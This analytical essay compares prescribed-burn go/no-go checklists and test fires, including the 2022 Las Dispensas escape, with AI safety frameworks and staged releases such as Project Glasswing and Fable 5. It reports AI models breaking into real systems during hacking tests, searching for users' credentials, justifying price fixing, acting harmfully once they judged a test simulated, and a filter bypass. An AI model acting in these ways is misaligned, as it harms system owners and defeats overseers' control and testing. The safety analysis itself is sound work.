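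Daily authorisation takes up managers' time. Officials at all four national forests that GAO examined said there were generally not enough qualified forest managers. Three of the four regions set up a virtual "desk" to find a qualified manager who could authorise a burn or attend in person. This keeps burning on schedule, but the person signing may know the site less well. Another region was preparing a proposal to relax the daily requirement for pile burns, even though one of the two burns behind the New Mexico fire was a pile burn.

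In March 2024, 18 months after the review, the changes were still interim guidance. They are Forest Service rules, and the national standard predates them, so it does not require the other four agencies to authorise burns one day at a time.

### AI safety frameworks as burn plans

An AI company's nearest equivalent to a burn plan is its safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework covers all of a company's models, so it is closer to PMS 484 than to the plan for a single burn. Separate reports give the details for each model. AI companies have no shared standard like NWCG's, and each writes its own rules.

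The frameworks' thresholds are mostly based on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, with thresholds called "High" and "Critical". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" in similar areas and adds harmful manipulation. These thresholds are descriptions; one of OpenAI's is that a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. Someone has to judge whether the test results meet that description, so the decision is more like a complexity rating than a humidity limit. It is open to the same error of giving too much credit to precautions.

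The people who give approval work for the company, much as the forest manager works for the Forest Service. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and a board committee can overrule leadership. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to its internal governance bodies.

Approvals under these two frameworks have no fixed expiry date. The companies test again when a model becomes substantially more capable, or at intervals they choose. Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, calls for a risk report every three to six months. Daily renewal would make little sense for a finished model, because its weights stay the same, but the conditions around it change when users find a new jailbreak or the developer gives it new tools. Developers would do better to borrow the checklist's preliminary question about changed conditions, and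 to add an expiry date in case nobody notices a change.

Burn plans and AI frameworks differ most in what happens after a bad result. A "no" stops a burn before anyone discusses amending the plan. AI frameworks leave more room to argue. Google DeepMind's safeguards have to pass a review of a "safety case", a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model rated High, but it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first acknowledge the change publicly and meet other conditions. Anthropic's earlier policy included a commitment to pause training if the necessary safeguards were not ready. Version 3 dropped that commitment and relies more on published reasoning about risk.

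The law adds some constraints. Companies that sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to define acceptable risk in advance and to go ahead only if a model meets their definition. This is fairly close to a go/no-go rule, although each company writes its own criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines for breaking it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither state sets the danger thresholds itself. In California, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons, whereas a forest manager must sign an amendment to a burn plan before the crew lights the fire.

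### Anthropic's checks before a test

Frameworks deal mainly with release, but the closest AI counterpart to the go/no-go checklist is a set of testing practices that Anthropic introduced after its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company asked of every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic had paused those tests and resumed them with the practices in place.

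By default, the sandbox should have no internet access, and its only outside connection should be to the model. Testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. Like a test fire, this exercise shows whether the boundary holds while conditions are easier to control.

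Testers should then confirm that the task can be completed. If the target computer is offline, for example, a model may look for another way to finish and can end up acting outside the exercise. This check has no obvious counterpart in a burn plan, because a fire doesn't look for other ways to reach a goal.

Every prompt should also state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network use. Anthropic wants testers to phrase these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the sandbox is misconfigured, the claim is false, and a model that believes it may conclude that the real computers it finds are part of the simulation. The instruction applies whether or not the connection is open.

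These practices are less strict than a burn checklist. Anthropic writes nearly all of them with "should", and some with "ideally". NWCG says that in burn plans "must" is binding, while "should" allows exceptions for good reason. Anthropic does not describe a form that a named person has to sign before each evaluation. Testers may also run one evaluation thousands of times after a single check, while a burn boss completes a new checklist each day.

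A strict rule that any failed check stops the work is harder to apply when there are many automated checks. Suppose that each check gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. Nine checks would then stop about 9 percent of safe burns, which a crew could probably accept. A hundred checks would stop about 63 percent of safe AI tests. Developers therefore need a way to overrule false alarms, but the same process can let real problems through.

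Anthropic has had this problem with the environments where it trains its models. By spring 2026, it was producing them faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month, found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using, and required every repaired one to pass a new review. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It could also borrow the amendment rule from burn plans, so that overruling a warning requires a written reason and a second person's signature before training continues.

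## The test fire, the first strips and staged access to AI models

Even when every answer on the go/no-go checklist is "yes", the crew lights a test fire before the rest of the unit to see how the vegetation burns that day. Those answers cover only what people can find out before there is any fire. The last instruction in Texas A&M Forest Service's *Prescribed Burning Go NoGo Checklist* (2025) is to light a test fire and record the conditions, location and results.

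### What a test fire should establish

The burn boss compares the test fire with the plan's predictions, but there is no numerical pass mark, so the decision rests on judgement. Choosing the site also takes judgement, because NWCG wants it to be both representative and easy to control, and in many units these requirements conflict. Fire is easiest to control where there is little to burn, but managers usually choose to burn a unit because it holds too much fuel.

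NWCG describes several ways that test fires have misled crews on past burns. Some crews lit their tests in cool or damp spots, where the flames were lower than in the rest of the unit. Others lit them early in the day and underestimated the afternoon fire.

A small test can also mislead because it is small. The main burn may have several lines of fire going at once, and lines that burn towards each other heat the fuel between them, so the flames where they meet are higher than either line would produce alone. The difference between the test and the main burn is greatest when a helicopter lights the main burn. A small test shows how easily the fuel catches and how the wind moves the fire, but with enough ignitions the fire's own energy can exceed the wind's.

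On a burn that lasts several days, the crew may use the fire already burning as the test. NWCG advises them to light a separate test fire if they have any doubt that the existing fire is a good guide.

### How crews widen a burn

After a successful test, crews usually burn a strip, called a blackline, along the inside of the boundary. When the main fire reaches it, there is nothing left to burn. On a slope, crews tend to start at the top so that the fire backs downhill slowly, with low flames.

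Igniters then walk lines further into the unit, dribbling burning fuel from a hand-held torch. Each new strip of fire burns the short distance to ground that has already burned. The width of the strip controls the flames, because a narrow strip gives the fire little room to build up. After any strip, the crew can stop and watch. Planners also divide large projects into smaller units with their own boundaries, as at Las Dispensas, which had ten.

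The crew learns something from each strip about how the next one will burn. Burning the strip also removes fuel that could have carried the fire across the boundary. NWCG therefore accepts that a large burn may warrant a lower complexity rating once the crew has finished the blackline and burned some of the interior.

A staged AI release can provide information, but giving a model to 50 organisations first makes the model safer to give to everyone only if somebody uses the interval to fix something.

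### Las Dispensas, 6 April 2022

The crew planned to burn Unit 10, about 150 acres in the Santa Fe National Forest. The district was trying to catch up after two years of delays. Snow had fallen the weekend before, but a drier air mass was moving in. According to the USDA Forest Service reviewers, at 09:38 a dispatcher read out a forecast low of 9 to 13 percent humidity, which meant it could fall below the plan's minimum of 12 percent.

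Contractors had cleared the edge of the unit the year before and dragged the cut branches at least 66 feet inside. This left light fuel beside the fireline and a band of heavy debris further in, some of it under trees with low branches.

At 11:34 the crew lit the test fire in two inches of pine needles, on top of a knob at the northwest end of the unit. They chose the knob because it held very little heavy fuel and they thought they could easily put the fire out there. Crew members later described the ground as "scabby" and recalled that the fire took a while to get going. Where heavy fuel lay under a tree, the tree torched, meaning the fire climbed it and set the crown alight.

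At 12:20 the northern ignition team was already lighting further along the knob, but the burn boss didn't tell dispatch that the test had been successful until 12:34. The burn boss may have judged the test successful some minutes before reporting it, but there is no clear pause in the record between the test and the main burn.

The southern team started at 13:00. The first small spot fire appeared on the northern side at 13:35 and caused no trouble. The supervisors agreed to be patient. They did not expect to finish the unit that day, and planned to find a good place to stop in the evening.

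Soon afterwards the wind began to shift. The trainee leading the northern ignition asked for one more pass, with a single igniter carrying fire down to the foot of the slope. The igniter then came back up without telling anyone, lighting a second line on the way. As the crew waited for the fire to come together, it grew fiercer in the heavy debris and trees began to torch in groups. At about 14:26 embers started a 10-by-20-foot spot fire, which the crew stopped at a quarter of an acre.

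The northern team paused ignition, then began another pass at 15:45. Their supervisor radioed to hold them back, but the igniters had already reached the foot of the slope. Ten minutes later the burn boss reported several new spot fires and stopped all ignition. By 16:15 there were more spot fires than the crew could contain. The forest manager declared a wildfire at 16:38, four hours and four minutes after the burn boss reported a successful test fire.

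A lookout recorded the weather every hour. The reviewers later recalculated the humidity from the lookout's temperature readings.

| Time | Humidity recorded | Humidity recalculated | Strongest wind (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 30% | 30% | 8 |
| 12:00 | 25% | 24% | 10 |
| 13:00 | 22% | 11% | 6 |
| 14:00 | 23% | 23% | 10 |
| 15:00 | 18% | 13% | 15 |
| 16:00 | 10% | 6% | 15 |

If the recalculated figure for 13:00 is right, the burn was outside its prescription less than half an hour after the test ended. But that figure may be an error, since the humidity would have had to halve and then double again within two hours. Even without that figure, it is clear that the crew tested the fire at 25 to 30 percent humidity and was still lighting new fire when the air was much drier.

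### Why the test said so little

The USDA Forest Service reviewers concluded that the crew had followed its approved plan and believed conditions were within the prescription. But they also reported two departures from the plan, so perhaps they meant that nobody had knowingly broken it. The plan called for a test fire in a place representative of the unit, and they judged that the knob was not representative. It also called for weather readings every half hour once the humidity came close to 12 percent, and they found no record of these readings. The reviewers did not count the test fire among the factors that contributed to the escape. That seems too generous, because the burn boss relied on it to send crews into a different kind of fuel.

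A test is informative only to the extent that a dangerous unit would fail it more often than a safe one. Suppose, using invented figures, that one unit in ten is dangerous that day and that a safe unit passes any test 95 percent of the time. If the crew tests on an easy spot, where a dangerous unit might pass 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 10 percent to 9.5 percent, and the crew learns almost nothing. In typical fuel, where a dangerous unit might pass 30 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance to 3.4 percent.

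The test fire on the knob was mild overall, but it did give one useful warning. Trees torched where there was heavy fuel beneath them, and that part of the test site most resembled the ground the crew was about to light. The torching was a reason to stop, or at least to light a second test in the debris with extra crews standing by. Even the second test might have looked manageable at noon, so the crew would have needed to repeat it as the air dried.

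Some crew members thought, before the burn and again after the test, that the dry conditions increased the risk, but they accepted the assignment. The reviewers suggested that the supervisors of ignition and holding record whether they agree with the decision to go ahead. At Las Dispensas, this might have revealed the doubts while the fire was still on the knob.

### Early staged releases

In 2019 OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2, much as a burn crew might test progressively heavier fuel, and waited about three months between versions to watch for misuse. In May it also released text samples from all four versions so that other researchers could train people and software to recognise machine-written text.

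By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it published the full model. None of the earlier stages had led it to stop the next release. The lack of evidence could have meant that the model was harmless, or that the smaller versions were not good enough to be worth misusing, in which case it was a poor guide to the risks of the largest. The delay had also become much less effective in August, when two other researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-size model.

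Toby Shevlane argued in *Structured Access* (2022) that developers should let people use a model through an interface the developer controls instead of handing over the weights. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's site, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. These levels do not specify what evidence a developer needs before moving from one to the next.

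### Mythos Preview: two months with the defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. The article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that the company had never before published a full test report for a model it was not selling. The partners were to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools, so the release was an attempt at a blackline as well as a test fire.

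The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions before with an earlier Claude model.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. By then Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75, or 14 percent. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

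On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need very strong safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, the company released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to a public launch in under three months.

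The two statements may be consistent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch and had set the filters to block many harmless requests as a margin for error. The new safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June. But Anthropic did not announce beforehand what result would show that they were ready, so outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic ended the limited stage because the model passed or because the company wanted to move on.

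The blackline of patched software was still thin at the general release. A patch took two weeks on average, so maintainers had probably fixed many more of the 530 flaws by 9 June. But on 22 May Anthropic said it was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a reported flaw, and it had not yet reported most of the flaws the model had flagged. The safety of Fable 5's release therefore depended more on its filters than on fixes to the world's software.

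Project Glasswing had done little to test those filters, because the partners used the model to look for vulnerabilities, which is work that Fable 5's filters are supposed to block. Their results were valuable evidence of what the model could do, but the public was getting a different combination of model and safeguards. Anthropic tested that combination separately, with staff and hired attackers. Within three days of the launch, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the filters, and it imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model.

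Anthropic considered the bypass minor, because much weaker models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and restored access on 1 July. The new filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company learned something about its safeguards from the general release that it had not learned in two months with friendly partners.

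Anthropic has never released the less restricted form of the model to the general public, although it now lets more organisations apply for it. For the most dangerous abilities, limited access has become a lasting arrangement. This is reasonable, and a release plan should allow for it, because a stage is a weak test if the next one must always follow.

### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and grew faster. By 14 April the company was extending it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). OpenAI wanted to use objective criteria such as identity checks, and to automate them over time, so that it would not have to decide case by case who deserved to defend themselves.

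OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards. For verified defenders, the model refused less often on tasks such as analysing malicious software. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also attack a live system if the user had authority to test it. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

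OpenAI's order was therefore the reverse of Anthropic's. The public received the ordinary model about two weeks before the first defenders received the permissive one. Feedback from the defenders could help OpenAI decide whom to trust with fewer restrictions, but it came too late to inform the general release. OpenAI also published little about what it had learned. It reported that early users had confirmed serious vulnerabilities and left the details for a later technical article.

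A burn boss who decides to wait does not have to worry that a neighbour will light the same unit, but an AI developer that withholds a model may find that a competitor releases a similar one. Axios reported in *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) that by 7 May, a month after Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview, recent tests suggested GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so attackers did not simply gain an equivalent tool. But Anthropic could not count on its partners having a long head start, however carefully it staged its own release.

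### Has any stage delayed the next?

Several releases in 2026 were delayed or restricted, but apparently never because of what outside users found during limited access. In August, OpenAI postponed its Astra model after internal safety tests showed critical hacking ability, according to *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026). In late September, the company held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems said (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

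On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model to allow time for new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that the delay could be extended if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A delay that depends on progress is closer to a go/no-go decision than a fixed pause is, although Anthropic itself decides what counts as satisfactory.

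The government caused the other interruptions, the order that took Fable 5 offline and the limits on GPT-5.6. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer".

Internal testing has stopped a release more than once, according to the public record. The evidence that limited external access can do the same is weaker. Partners may have found nothing alarming, developers may have fixed problems without announcing them, or the partners may have been unlikely to encounter the problems that would justify a delay.

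### Anthropic's audits before release

Internal tests can miss serious problems too. After Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting clues about whether the model was in a simulation or on the real internet. It has since added one.

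There had been milder signs before the break-ins, as there had been on the knob at Las Dispensas. In earlier tests, Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer to search for users' credentials. Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a business exercise after describing the practice as unethical. Anthropic had published both findings, and it now regards the break-ins as more severe cases of the same two faults, reading evidence selectively and pursuing a task recklessly. A developer can know that a model has a fault without knowing how much damage that fault could do in other conditions.

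Some of the evidence was also in logs that had gone unread. The break-ins happened during a type of evaluation that Anthropic regularly runs before a release, so its pre-release testing had recorded the behaviour that its audits missed. The January incident went unnoticed until August. These exercises require the model to retrieve a hidden piece of information, and the score does not show where the model looked for it. A developer has to search thousands of pages of logs to find that out, whereas a burn boss can hardly overlook a torching tree during a test fire.

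An AI model that can recognise a test may behave better or worse in it than it would elsewhere, and the developer may not know which. Fire doesn't pose this difficulty, because pine needles burn the same way whether or not the burn boss calls the fire a test. When Anthropic put two newer models through a simulation of the most serious incident, the models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. The company is therefore cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

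### What a small stage can reveal

Small stages readily reveal frequent problems that users notice. Unnecessary refusals are the clearest example. If a filter wrongly blocks one request in 50, a few hundred requests will be enough to show it. Defenders complained about refusals, and OpenAI gave them more permissive models. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to pass fewer harmless requests to a weaker model as testing continued after launch.

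This feedback is lopsided because people whose legitimate work the filter blocks have good reason to report it, while someone who gets past it to plan an attack will keep quiet. A developer that adjusts its safeguards mainly in response to user reports will tend to loosen them.

Rare harms are much harder to find. By the rule of three, if n independent uses pass without a failure, the developer cannot rule out about 3N/n failures in a next stage of N uses. Suppose that partners make a million requests without serious harm and the public then makes a billion. The first stage would not rule out about 3,000 serious failures in the second. Widening access in smaller steps helps if the developer can detect failures before the next step, because a tenfold increase would leave about 30 failures possible instead of 3,000.

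At the rate of break-ins in Anthropic's first search, 1,000 independent tests would have had a 4 percent chance of including at least one break-in, and 10,000 tests would have had a 35 percent chance. The real chances were probably lower because the break-ins came in clusters.

However, the break-ins were rare mainly because the conditions for them were rare. Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 80 percent of the simulation's runs. At that rate, three runs would give a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one such action, but someone has to think of the right conditions first. When testers can imagine the dangerous situation, building it deliberately, like lighting the test fire in the debris, is far more efficient than running more ordinary tests. The volume of use matters most for finding failures that nobody has imagined, or that occur only occasionally even in the worst conditions.

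Some harms appear only at scale. At Las Dispensas, two lines of fire were more dangerous together than either alone. A single report of a software flaw is helpful, but thousands can overwhelm the volunteers who fix the code. The limited stage did give a warning of this problem, because Anthropic's own scanning was large enough to produce the first complaints. A small stage is less likely to show what happens when attackers share a working jailbreak, which others can then use without the skill needed to create it.

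Limiting a stage to trusted users makes it safer because it excludes the people most likely to cause deliberate harm, but it also means the stage provides little information about them. Anthropic's security requirements and OpenAI's identity checks both involve this trade-off, much as the Las Dispensas crew's choice of the knob did. Hired attackers can provide some of the missing information, but only if they test the same model and filters that the public will get. Their work also stops when the contract ends, so a developer could keep some of them on through every stage and base each decision to widen access on what they find.

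## Burn windows, targets and the cost of waiting

Pausing between steps works only if people can tolerate the delay. A burn crew that stops for the day may not get another chance that season, because suitable days are scarce and hard to predict.

### How many days a crew gets

Vegetation has to be dry enough to carry a flame and damp enough to keep the flame low. *Trends in prescribed fire weather windows from 2000 to 2022 in California* (Fossum, Collins and colleagues, 2024) sets numerical limits for these conditions, based on burn plans by experienced local crews. Sticks one to three inches thick had to contain between 10 and 20 percent moisture, because wetter sticks wouldn't light reliably and drier ones would probably make the fire burn harder than the plan allowed. The study also required five consecutive hours of suitable temperature, humidity and wind, followed by 24 hours without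 very hot, dry or windy weather, since a fire keeps burning after the crew has finished lighting it.

By that standard, Plumas County, in the northern Sierra Nevada, had about 28 burn days a year, while Sonoma County, on the coast, had about 125. Plumas had ten burn days in an average autumn but only one in the worst.

These criteria are stricter than the Las Dispensas plan, which allowed burning at 12 percent humidity. Fossum and colleagues set the minimum for conifer forest at 20 percent, so 6 April 2022 would not have counted as a burn day. New Mexico may need a lower minimum because its climate is drier, but a planner who is short of burn days can also create more by widening the prescription.

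A burn needs an available crew and regulatory permission as well as suitable weather. Wildfires tie up crews in summer and autumn, and California's air regulator is more likely to forbid burning in winter because of smoke. Fossum and colleagues found that these limits removed more days in Sonoma than in Plumas. Suppose a crew is free on 60 percent of Plumas's 28 days and the regulator allows burning on 70 percent. If the two are independent, about 12 days remain. The real number could be lower, because neighbouring sites usually have good days at the same time, and several burn bosses then want the same engines.

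Worsnop, Hoell and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing windows of opportunity for prescribed pile and broadcast burning*, used 15,468 burn permits issued in Northern California between 2011 and 2024. They assumed that the weather on days when people burned was close to what the burn plans allowed, then counted how often such weather occurred. Pile burns outnumbered broadcast burns four to one. Most pile burns took place in November and December, while broadcast burns peaked in June and October.

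Broadcast burns and pile burns need different weather. Broadcast burns in February tended to follow warm, dry spells, while pile burns in October tended to come with cool, wet ones. In October, broadcast windows were three times as common as pile windows.

Worsnop and colleagues concluded that the region has ample opportunities to burn throughout the year. This is compatible with the low count in Plumas, because a burn boss who has prepared one site cannot use a good day a hundred miles away. Their method may also overcount these opportunities. They removed six burns that matched known escapes, but crews on some of the remaining burns may have worked at the edge of their prescription and been lucky.

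### How warming shifts the window

Randy Moore, then chief of the Forest Service, wrote in the foreword to the Las Dispensas review that climate change was narrowing the windows for safe burning. But in California, Fossum and colleagues found that between 2000 and 2022 burn days became less common in Plumas County and more common in Sonoma County. Winter burn days increased in both.

Data from 23 years in two counties are too limited to answer the question for the whole West. Earlier studies covered larger areas, but Worsnop and colleagues point out that one used weather limits written for southern forests and another combined 22 burn plans from across the western states. Neither set of limits was designed for Northern California.

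Extra winter burn days help only if agencies can use them. Smoke rules are most restrictive in winter, and the USDA Forest Service reviewers noted that fewer people and less equipment are available outside the main season, so an agency could gain burn days and still burn less.

### The limits of a forecast

According to GAO, forecasters generally cannot predict wind in mountains accurately more than seven days ahead. Managers often have to book crews and notify the public before they can get an accurate wind forecast.

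The district announced the Las Dispensas burn on 8 March 2022 and cancelled it on 18 March because of snow and wet roads. It also cancelled several other burns that month because the wind was too strong and the dead wood too wet. By 6 April, 19 days after the Las Dispensas cancellation, the air was too dry, even though fresh snow had covered the site for part of that time.

The National Weather Service issues "spot" forecasts for individual sites on request. The requests for Las Dispensas contained errors, such as listing the burn area as 1,204 acres instead of about 150. Of the two nearest automatic weather stations, one was out of service and the other stood beyond a ridge, in a different local climate. The forecast was for westerly winds, but the lookout recorded winds from the east and southeast for much of the afternoon.

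Crew members later told the reviewers that forecasts seldom matched conditions at the site, because the terrain changed the wind. The reviewers still found that the crew had relied too heavily on the forecast. They recommended a portable weather station for every district, to track how site conditions changed in the weeks before a burn.

### The backlog behind Las Dispensas

The Santa Fe National Forest had lost a lot of time before 2022. A government shutdown sent most Forest Service employees home in December 2018. From September 2019 to October 2020, a court injunction to protect the Mexican spotted owl restricted thinning and burning throughout the region. The pandemic sent most employees home again in March 2020. According to the USDA Forest Service reviewers, these delays created a sense of urgency to "catch up".

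National targets were rising at the same time. The Forest Service had been burning an average of 1.4 million acres a year, and would probably have to burn between 2.5 million and 4 million to meet the aims of a 2021 infrastructure law. Without more burn days, crews would have to burn roughly two to three times as much on each one.

In early April, a crew was available, the forecast seemed to fit the prescription, and the wind would disperse the smoke. The reviewers concluded that this narrow window, together with unrealistic expectations, led people to accept risks they had not foreseen. District employees felt pressure to "accomplish the mission". The ignition authorisation cited the recent snow as mitigating the long drought, because people thought the snow had left the fuel moist. However, sampling showed that living pine and fir needles had become much drier between 16 March and 3 April.

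GAO found similar pressure elsewhere. Some staff felt they had to burn despite doubts about the weather or the crew, because the project might otherwise wait until the next season or lose its funding. They might then burn at the upper limits of the prescription, which the rules allow. Another burn escaped in an area under drought after managers changed the order of ignition so that aircraft could light a larger area. Staff had raised concerns but felt pressure to go ahead to meet goals for reducing wildfire risk.

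All these accounts come from burns that escaped or from interviews about them, so they can't be used to estimate reliably how much pressure adds to the risk. At Las Dispensas, managers had resisted the pressure at least once, when they cancelled the burn in March.

### Rasmussen's account of drift

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how ordinary pressure can make work more dangerous. He described work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation fails financially, the workload becomes unacceptable, or accidents happen. Managers push for efficiency and workers look for easier ways to do the job, and both move everyday practice towards the accident boundary. This can happen without anyone deciding to be reckless, because each small shortcut saves effort and usually does no harm.

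The boundary for accidents is also the hardest to see. A manager knows straight away when the district misses an acreage target, but a burn that nearly escaped can look like any other success. If burning at the edge of the prescription carried a 1 percent chance of escape, a crew would have an even chance of completing 69 such burns without one. The Las Dispensas burn boss had led at least 12 burns at that qualification level since 2015. At a 1 percent risk, 12 burns would pass without an escape 89 percent of the time, so a good personal record would be weak evidence of how close to the edge someone had been working.

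Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could hold back this drift for long, because the pressure never stops. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. Burn managers could make it visible by recording how close every fire, including the successful ones, came to its limits. Las Dispensas fits his account only partly, because the sudden loss of more than two years' work looks less like slow drift, and the review does not show that the district had been burning in steadily worse conditions.

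### The cost of not burning

The Las Dispensas project was meant to reduce the wildfire risk to the Gallinas watershed, which supplies drinking water to about 17,000 people in and around Las Vegas, New Mexico. In 2000 the Viveash Fire burned just west of the watershed and touched only a small part of it, yet ash and sediment reached the city's treatment works about 22 miles downstream. The forest above the city was still crowded before treatment, with 700 to 1,000 trees an acre, so leaving it alone carried a risk to the water supply.

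Thinning followed by burning also makes later wildfires less severe. Worsnop and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 40 studies in the western United States that put the reduction in severity at 62 to 72 percent.

Even an escaped burn can slow a later wildfire. Forest officials told GAO about a pile burn that spread further than planned. A few years later, a large wildfire slowed and changed direction when it reached the burned ground. In their view, this gave firefighters more options and protected a nearby community and the headwaters of an important water source. The officials had helped carry out the burn, so they had a reason to see it favourably, and one lucky result does not offset the damage from other escapes. But counting only the harm from escapes would leave out benefits like this one.

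Whether a manager should wait depends on how soon the next good day is likely to come. Suppose the chance of escape is 0.1 percent on an ordinary day and 1 percent at the edge of the prescription. Waiting for an ordinary day avoids 0.9 percentage points of risk. If that day will probably come next week, waiting is clearly better. If it is a year away, a wildfire might reach the unburned forest first. If the chance of that is 1 percent a year, it is about equal to the risk avoided by waiting, and the choice depends on which fire would do more damage. The wildfire may well be worse, because it can start in extreme weather with no crew nearby.

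This is a reasonable argument for sometimes burning on a marginal day, but it does not justify burning because a budget is about to expire. An expiring budget puts more pressure on the burn boss without making the forest more dangerous, and the agency or Congress could relieve that pressure by letting unspent funds carry over.

### Does AI capability build up like fuel?

Supporters of releasing AI in small steps also argue that if a developer held back several generations of models and then released the latest one, everyone would have to adjust to all the changes at once. With smaller steps, employers and lawmakers can adapt to each change, and defenders can fix software before attackers have equally good tools. Political institutions change far more slowly than AI does. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now do most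 of the programming at the leading AI companies.

People could also die because of delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a year's delay would mean many more deaths.

The comparison with fuel is weaker than it looks, though, because needles fall and trees grow whether or not anyone manages the forest. A model gains abilities because a developer trains it, so a developer that stops does not make its own next release more dangerous. The closest equivalent to fuel is hardware, because if chip makers keep improving their products during a pause, the first model trained afterwards could be a larger jump than usual. Even that build-up depends on companies continuing to make and buy chips. In *We Must Pace the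 Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei himself rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster and argues that the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do.

Rivals, however, do keep advancing while a single developer waits. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that a pause by one laboratory "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one, because it would mainly change which one was ahead, the newspaper Dawn reported. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public that same week, so the argument suited its interests. The argument is still partly right, since a rival could release a similar model a few months later. But a developer that pauses alone does remove the danger from its own tests and models, and several of the known break-ins in 2026 came from such tests.

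A pause can also come too early. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. A burn boss similarly has to choose a time when the fuel is neither too wet nor too dry, but can measure its moisture. Amodei has no comparable measurement for judging when a pause would be useful, and he runs a company that would have to slow down.

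### What would count as a release window

A burn boss waits for weather that nobody controls, but most of the conditions for a safe AI release depend on work that the developer or others could do. People therefore have to create the release window. For a model that is good at hacking, that window might look like this.

| Condition | When the window is open | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched systems | Maintainers have fixed the most serious flaws the model has found | Maintainers, with money and staff from the developer |
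| Readiness of defenders | Security teams have used the model and can handle its reports | Defenders, with early access |
| Safety staff | Enough people are free to read logs and respond to alarms | The developer |

The release of Fable 5 would have done poorly on the first condition, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of the flaws that Mythos Preview had flagged. A developer might reasonably decide that strong filters made up for this. If it wrote the conditions down beforehand, outsiders could at least see which one it had waived.

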